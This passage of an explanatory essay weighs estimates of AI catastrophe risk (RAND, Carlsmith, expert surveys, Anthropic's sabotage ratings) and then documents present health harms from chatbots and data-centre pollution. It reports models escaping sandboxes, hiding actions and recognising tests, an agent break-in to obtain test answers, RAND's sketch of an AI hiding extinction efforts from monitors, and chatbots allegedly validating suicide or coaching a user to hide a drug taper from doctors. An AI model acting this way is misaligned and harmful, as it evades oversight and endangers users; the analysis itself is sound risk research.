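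In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. It then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

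The team thinks that even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, although extinction would require killing almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought even higher lethality was probably possible, but an AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

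Ordinary climate change wouldn't end humanity either, since people could move as far as the poles. Deliberately heating the planet much more could end humanity if an AI system hid the effort from international monitors for long enough.

Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, but that each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and none could happen by accident. The system would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, and the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people. Present AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, so a system that killed most of humanity too early might lose electricity before it could finish.

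Advocates of the indifference argument would dispute that a system would need extinction as its objective, because it might wipe people out only as a means to something else. They would also point out that the team considered only dangers that people already recognise. Someone who can't see how a chess program could win from a given position shouldn't conclude that the program can't win.

The study also counted only complete extinction, so a war that killed seven billion people would count as survival. The team asked whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, so its work doesn't produce a probability. Vermeer doubts that forecasts of the probability are much use for policy.

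The team's assessment would probably change if robots could maintain power stations and chip factories by themselves, because that would remove one of the main obstacles. Better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons would probably change it too, by adding to the obstacles. Vermeer recommends both whether or not AI is the danger.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known attempt to calculate a probability is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

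1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy and persuasion (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
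4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

The product is about 5%. Using low and high guesses for each premise, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% estimate dates from the first public version of the paper, in April 2021. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10%.

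These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because some premises look different after more than five years of progress. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other four estimates gives about 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks the argument and adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Models now often write that they suspect they are being tested, so that precondition is at least partly met. A reliable way to train systems that accept correction would lower the estimate for the third premise and make the later premises matter less.

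The same method works for the five conditions set out at the beginning. The numbers below are invented. Each is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions to its left hold.

| Case | Goal | Harmful best means | No restraint | Capability | Failure to stop it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Capability is certain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
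| Restraint fails a tenth as often | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06% |
| Every guess is half as high again | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 4.6% |
| Every guess is a third lower | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08% |

The product changes in proportion to each probability, so doubling the probability of capability doubles the result. Small differences in several probabilities have a much larger combined effect when they are in the same direction, because they multiply. The people in the last two rows might not seem to disagree strongly about any single condition, but one thinks the catastrophe is almost 60 times as likely as the other does.

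People can also easily enter the wrong number in a column. Suppose someone enters 0.4 because they estimate that people would fail to stop 40% of dangerous AI systems. That figure might be an average of 70% for highly capable systems, which are good at hiding, and 10% for the rest. By that point the calculation covers only the capable systems, so the right number is 0.7, and the product rises from 0.6% to about 1%. Dependence between columns can also lower the product. If systems without restraint tend to give themselves away early, people might fail to stop only 20% of them, and the product would be 0.3%.

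Another mistake is to split an estimate into too many steps, which can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the remaining ones should be higher than first estimated.

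Splitting a step has a similar effect. If the 0.5 for capability covers designing a weapon, making it and releasing it, each part needs a probability of about 0.79 for the product to stay at 0.5. People reluctant to sound that confident about any part may write 0.5 for each, which lowers the product to 0.125. The list also describes only one route to disaster, and the probabilities of other routes have to be added.

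Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse by assuming that survival requires every safeguard to work, when often one is enough. If five safeguards each have an 80% chance of working and all five are needed, humanity's chance of surviving is only 33%.

Carlsmith tried to check for such effects by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as Carlsmith admits, because someone who has spent months thinking in terms of six premises may choose probabilities for the three that give the same answer.

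### Asking experts

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%.

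Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, which should have been lower than the broad question's 5%, since losing control is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. When the broad question was limited to 100 years, the median was again 5%. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

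Tournaments give people more time and a reason to be accurate. They also include superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead, usually without special knowledge of the subject. As Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. They made, debated and revised their forecasts over four stages.

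The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Individual forecasts differed even more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey wave from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause such an event under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant,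 while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Survey | Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | AI researchers | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
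| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | AI experts | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.1% |
| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | AI experts | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | AI experts | 10% |

The tournament and LEAP used different experts, and only LEAP asked them to assume a speed of progress, so the table doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The two LEAP figures are a better comparison because they come from the same panel, and the difference between them suggests how much the experts would revise their estimates if AI kept advancing quickly. The contrast is even greater for 2030, with estimates of 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The forecasters' main reason for the difference was that rapid progress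 leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks.

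So superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts. They also expect AI to reach an 80% success rate sooner on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median date as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A general tendency to underrate AI today therefore can't explain their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk, though they may have underrated AI then.

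Selection could explain why experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction. People who think AI might end humanity are more likely to become experts on that danger, while superforecasters earn the title on questions where it usually works to assume that things will continue much as before. Neither group's inclination is obviously right for an unprecedented event.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk, to find out what would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could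 copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

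### Forecasts that nobody can check

A common criticism of all these estimates is that they have no track record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of different days, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, and nobody would be alive to record the result if extinction happened.

The fact that AI hasn't killed everyone so far is almost no evidence for either high or low estimates of the risk, and waiting another decade would add little. Suppose someone considers a 10% and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by 2100 equally plausible. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the higher figure is right only from 50% to about 49.6%.

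Researchers can check the same people's shorter-term forecasts instead. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so these results don't favour either group's view of extinction. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. On four questions about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

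That is a reason to take AI experts somewhat more seriously about how fast AI will improve, but less of a reason to take them more seriously about whether improved AI will kill people. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction. The institute plans to look again when the questions about 2030 have answers.

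Even recording a forecast correctly can be difficult. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute corrected its report of one early result after readers pointed out what the question had actually asked. Panellists had predicted how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress, which isn't the same as estimating the probability of that progress.

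Defenders of such forecasts can reply that governments have to judge the risk anyway when they decide how much to spend on safety. A government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate, and the difference between 0.38% and 3% is too uncertain to settle a policy by itself.

### Ratings of particular models

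AI companies mostly describe the risk from their own models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so in this case observations did change an estimate. In November it also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 "low".

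These ratings cover the risk that a model misuses its access within an organisation in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of safety research. This is a narrower event than the end of humanity. Anthropic considered eight ways it could happen, including a model escaping to outside computers and a model influencing decisions within a major government.

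*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic uses a form of decomposition with verbal ratings instead of numbers. The company judges the expected harm from misalignment already seen in its models to be low, and says it would probably catch the problem in time. It thinks severe misalignment is very unlikely to be affecting a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone noticing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it would prevent a catastrophe.

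Verbal ratings such as "low" are hard to multiply. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low factors could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The ratings also depend on each other. Several rest on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic detecting it. If that claim is wrong, a lack of evidence for hidden misbehaviour is no longer reassuring, and several ratings would have to rise together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than expected and may change suddenly as they grow.

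The evidence for Mythos 5.2 included more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because Mythos 5.2 so often suspects a test, this result is weaker evidence for a low rating than a similar result would be from a model that didn't.

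After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The pause protects outsiders, but such tests also revealed some of the worst behaviour.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low but complains that ratings like this are judgment calls. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 was better at hiding its actions than earlier models, though not enough to overturn the argument that the risk is low. Mowshowitz worries that a company that assesses each model by how it differs from the last may accept many small changes without reconsidering the whole case.

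Anthropic has an obvious interest in rating the danger low, since it sells the models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and might have to delay a release if the rating were high. Outside reviewers help, but the company has had some control over them too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

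METR had much better access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster research leaves less time to find faults in one model before building the next. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

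The reviewers and critics also have some stake in the answer. People who work on AI safety may get more money and attention if the danger seems large, and a company can attract investors by suggesting that its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. This doesn't show that anyone is wrong, but it is a reason to prefer assessments whose evidence outsiders can examine.

International bodies have less to gain from any one model, but they tend not to give probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence and the disagreement among experts but gives no overall probability of loss of control. It found that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but this finding predates the incidents of July 2026.

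The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI examined OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the views of the panel and the report aren't fully independent.

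The break-in should raise estimates of how likely agents are to pursue a task by forbidden means, and how likely companies are to fail to contain them at first. It should raise estimates of extinction risk less, because the agents were trying to get test answers and people stopped them. A failure to stop agents pursuing a larger goal would be much stronger evidence of that risk.

### Would the system have judged humans harmful?

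None of the four methods gives the probability that an AI system harms people because it judges them harmful. RAND's team assumed that extinction was the aim and didn't ask where that aim came from. Carlsmith's estimate covers systems that seek power in unintended ways, whether or not they judge people harmful. The LEAP survey counts a catastrophe if AI directly causes it, regardless of motive. Anthropic's eight pathways describe only what a model might do.

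A catastrophe caused by such a judgment can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe from any motive. If the probability of the latter is 10%, the LEAP experts' median estimate if progress is rapid, and a machine's verdict on humanity caused one in a hundred of these catastrophes, the probability of a catastrophe caused by such a verdict would be 0.1%. Nobody has measured that share, and people who quote the 10% in support of the popular story are treating the share as 100%.

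LEAP's definition would also miss some of the scenarios in this debate. If a system persuaded everyone to stop having children, as in Russell's climate example, the population would fall over decades with no mass deaths in any five-year period, so it wouldn't count. The definition also wouldn't cover a world like the one in *With Folded Hands*, where people live long, safe lives under guard. The 2023 survey's wording would probably include both, but its 5% combines them with every other way people might die out or lose control.

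## How do these scenarios differ from the harm AI already does to health?

In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He had become increasingly anxious about the climate. His widow, who found the conversations after his death, told the newspaper La Libre that he had offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI.

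The man proposed the bargain himself, although the case resembles the environmental claim. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, which summarises the newspaper's report, describes a chatbot that followed his reasoning almost every time, seemed to push him deeper into his worries, and didn't try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicide. Eliza went along with a distressed user, and nothing in the account suggests that it had a plan for the climate. It ran on GPT-J, a freely available language model far weaker than today's models.

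Some retellings reverse the roles of the man and the chatbot. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the chatbot, Eliza, as encouraging the sacrifice. Software wrote the entry's summary, which is also inconsistent about which model Eliza used.

The widow is convinced that her husband would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agrees. They knew him well, but the widow had been worried about his mental state before the intense conversations began. The chatbot's founder said users who express suicidal thoughts now see a message directing them to prevention services. Such a message might have helped this man, but teaching the chatbot to value people above the planet would probably have made no difference.

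### Lawsuits over chatbots

Since then, many families have made similar allegations in American courts. Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from the families' complaints, which present one side's case.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025 the judge let claims including product liability and negligence go ahead, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) reports that the judge said the company's lawyers had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to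 settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit. No jury heard the case, and the settlement doesn't establish what caused the death. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and sometimes deterred him from seeking help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded in court that November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* notes that the company also blamed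 his misuse of the product.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still write something harmful in another message. OpenAI told the New York Times, in a statement that Semafor quotes, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The statement is some of the better evidence in the dispute, since the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

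Adults have died too. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* covers a suit by the mother of a 40-year-old man. She says ChatGPT convinced him that choosing to live was wrong. OpenAI called the death very tragic and said it was reviewing the claims.

In February 2026 a California judge ordered that a group of these cases, including the Raines', be handled together. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists at least nine. In April a federal judge let another suit continue. It alleges that ChatGPT led a man to kill his mother and himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports the ruling, which was procedural and did not decide whether the allegation was true. OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar one in a state court, but the judge doubted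 that the state case would resolve the federal one.

Thirteen more complaints against OpenAI followed on 13 and 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits, and that Florida had already sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly promoted violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. Deception may be easier to prove than wrongful death because it depends more on what the company said and knew than on one person's state of mind.

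The private suits filed that week vary in strength. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors charged her in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

None of the rulings above decides whether a chatbot caused a death. Courts must first settle whether a chatbot counts as a product, since they have usually treated software as a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), claims of negligence and wrongful death will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. In March 2026, juries found against technology companies over harm to young people, but those verdicts concerned Meta's products and Google's YouTube, not chatbots (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms*, 2026).

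Even if the plaintiffs won every case, the verdicts wouldn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. ChatGPT has about 900 million users. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have mentioned their distress to it. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, so they don't appear in the court records. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots.

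### The epilepsy case

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. She had learned she would lose her job at Amazon and worried that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was affecting her speech and would spoil her job interviews. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October.

Their complaint alleges that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day schedule for her to go from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports further allegations that the chatbot told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it.

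Some of this account has support outside the complaint. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death*. The Times found that the chatbot repeatedly supported her decision, and that she expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered reducing the drug, given her history.

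City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner recorded the daughter's death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, her level of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine was about a fifth of the lowest level normally considered effective. Stopping such a drug is known to be dangerous, so a link between the reduction and her death is medically plausible. It is harder to establish whether she would have stopped without the chatbot.

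OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that the model was an old one that it removed from the consumer app the day after she died. It also said that newer models are better at recognising emergencies and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but they give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The family's legal argument is that the company therefore knew how to build a firm limit and didn't build one here. OpenAI could answer that a firm limit would also stop the chatbot from explaining a leaflet to someone who can't reach a doctor. But a limit could let the chatbot discuss a drug and still prevent it from writing a schedule for stopping the drug.

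If the allegations are true, this case is nearly the opposite of what the protection claim describes. The humanoids in Williamson's story override people for their own good, whereas GPT-4o allegedly helped Wan do what she said she wanted, even as her messages contained more and more reasons to reconsider.

### How good is the advice?

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks chatbot misuse first for 2026, above a sudden loss of hospital computer systems and fake or substandard medical products. In one test by ECRI, an independent American patient-safety organisation, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. ECRI also points out that nobody has validated general chatbots for medical use, although more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health.

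The ranking reflects the judgment of experts who draw on incident reports, investigations and product tests. It isn't a count of injuries, so chatbots' first place doesn't mean they hurt more patients than anything else on the list.

Controlled studies give a better idea of how often advice goes wrong, and why. In a randomised study that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what might be wrong in invented medical cases and where to go for help. The language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual methods. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap suggests that a chatbot's score on a medical exam is a poor guide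 to what happens when someone leaves out the important symptom or misreads the reply.

In interviews for *AI in Neurological Health Care*, one participant worried that a patient might feel unwell on the full dose of a drug, have no appointment for six months, and lower the dose on an AI system's advice. This doesn't show how often that happens, but it resembles what Wan's parents allege. The long wait for an appointment is also a cause in this scenario, since people who can see a doctor soon have less need to ask a chatbot.

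### Pollution from data centres

Data centres harm health in a more familiar way, because the power plants and generators that supply them burn fuel. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate the resulting deaths in the United States. They work in four steps:

1. They calculate data centres' share of electricity use in each of 14 regions and attribute the same share of the power plants' pollution to them. They then add the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow.
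2. A model from the Environmental Protection Agency, called COBRA, estimates where the wind carries the pollution and how much fine particulate matter ends up in each county's air. These particles are small enough to get deep into the lungs.
3. COBRA converts the added particles into illness and deaths, using studies of how death rates rise with pollution.
4. It assigns a monetary value to each death, asthma attack and so on, and adds them up.

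The third step uses a simple formula. If *D* people die in a county each year, and data centres account for *x* micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of its air, then the deaths attributed to data centres are

*D* × (1 − e^(−*βx*)),

where *β* is about 0.0064 in the low estimate and 0.0113 in the high one. In a county with 10,000 deaths a year, 0.1 micrograms would account for between 6 and 11 of them.

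For the whole country, a revised version of the paper from 2026 gives these estimates:

| Year | Deaths | Health cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, slow growth in data centres | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, fast growth in data centres | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

Power plants account for over 90% of the 2023 deaths and backup generators for the rest. The total is only about 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings, but households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the national average. Some of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in Virginia.

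The 433 deaths are a statistical estimate, so nobody could name the people who died. It is well established that fine particles kill, but the number depends on assumptions. COBRA uses a simplified model of the weather, and its emissions figures reflect the regulations in force in May 2018. Assigning data centres an average share of the pollution could also understate their effect if their demand keeps old coal plants open, as Han and colleagues say is already happening in some regions. But the figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, so AI is responsible for only part of the total.

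More direct evidence comes from Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, which gas turbines emit. From April to July 2026, the amount over the area near the turbines was about 50% higher than on the same days in the previous two years. Among 656 urban locations in the United States, no other had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020.

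The researchers checked other explanations. The increase spread downwind and grew as the operators added turbines. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. About 116,000 people live in the polluted area. Three quarters of them are Black, and two thirds live across the state line in Tennessee. The nearest official monitors for the gas are about 25 kilometres away.

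The estimate of deaths is less certain than the satellite measurements because it again relies on models. Qiang and colleagues' main figure is about 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Using a different air-quality model raises the figure to 6.0, and using a newer study of how pollution affects death rates raises it to 8.5. All three estimates count only deaths from particles that form from the turbines' nitrogen oxides, so they leave out childhood asthma, ozone and the soot that the turbines emit directly.

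Nearly all the deaths come from turbines without a standard device that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Fitting the device to new turbines would prevent harm worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. But Mississippi treats the turbines as temporary, and over one short stay the device costs more than the harm it prevents. The same is true if the state counts only harm to its own residents, because more than 80% of the deaths happen elsewhere. A calculation that leaves out people in Tennessee also has a misspecified objective, although no AI system made it.

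Han and colleagues give an even closer parallel to Russell's climate example. They simulated a large technology company that moves computing work among its 13 American data centres. When the schedule minimised only carbon emissions, emissions fell by 7.2% but the estimated health cost rose by 2.8%, because the places with the lowest carbon emissions were often not those where pollution did people the least harm. A schedule that minimised only the health cost cut it by 26% and also cut carbon emissions by 0.9%. So an optimising system with a climate objective could make people slightly sicker without anyone intending it. The fix is simple in this case because researchers can estimate the harm to health and add it to the objective, but it is much harder when nobody knows what the objective has left out.

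### Weapons, surveillance and lost jobs

People can also use AI deliberately in ways that damage health. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, a 2023 analysis by McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues in BMJ Global Health, describes three such uses. Governments and others can use AI to watch and manipulate people. Armies can use weapons that find and attack human targets without supervision, and cheap drones could carry such weapons in huge numbers. Employers can replace workers with AI, and unemployment is strongly associated with poor health.

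The evidence for the three differs. The BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* notes that at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance in 2023, but this figure doesn't measure any effect on health. The job losses were a forecast of tens to hundreds of millions over ten years. The link between unemployment and illness is well documented, but its size depends on what happens to people who lose their jobs. A country with generous benefits and retraining might see much less harm.

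McCoy and colleagues also warn that a self-improving general AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they call for halting its development until governments regulate it. They evidently think it is consistent to worry about both drones and extinction.

### Benefits to health

Armitage, whose main subject is the danger from general AI, lists better diagnosis, disease surveillance and more efficient services among the benefits of present systems. A Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women measured some of these benefits. For half the women, two radiologists read each set of X-rays, as is usual. For the other half, AI software picked out the riskier images for two readings and left the rest to a single radiologist. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and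 5.0 in the other. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group.

Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths, since some of those cancers might never have made anyone ill. But this evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims about AI's benefits or harms to health, because the women were randomly assigned to groups.

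The benefit doesn't cancel the harms described above. It comes from a different kind of system, in which software screens X-rays and a doctor makes the decision, and it helps different people from those harmed. A country could keep the screening software and still require filters on turbines or stricter limits on what chatbots say about prescriptions.

### How the scenarios compare

*Extinction of the human species* describes three routes from AI to catastrophe: people using AI in war, AI speeding up dangerous science beyond anyone's ability to govern it, and a highly capable system that people can't control and that is indifferent to their survival. In the first two, people could make all the harmful choices. The last column below covers only scenarios like the third and other claims about what an AI system might do by itself.

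| | Chatbots | Data-centre pollution | Weapons, surveillance and job loss | Catastrophic scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A chatbot agrees with a distressed user or gives bad advice | Power plants and generators burn fuel | People use AI against others or in place of workers | A system pursues a goal by harmful means |
| Role of the system's goals | Indirect, where training rewarded pleasing users | None | Small, since people choose the purpose | Central |
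| Type of evidence | Chat records, allegations and tests of advice | Satellite measurements and health models | Records of use, and forecasts | Theory, simulations and a few incidents |
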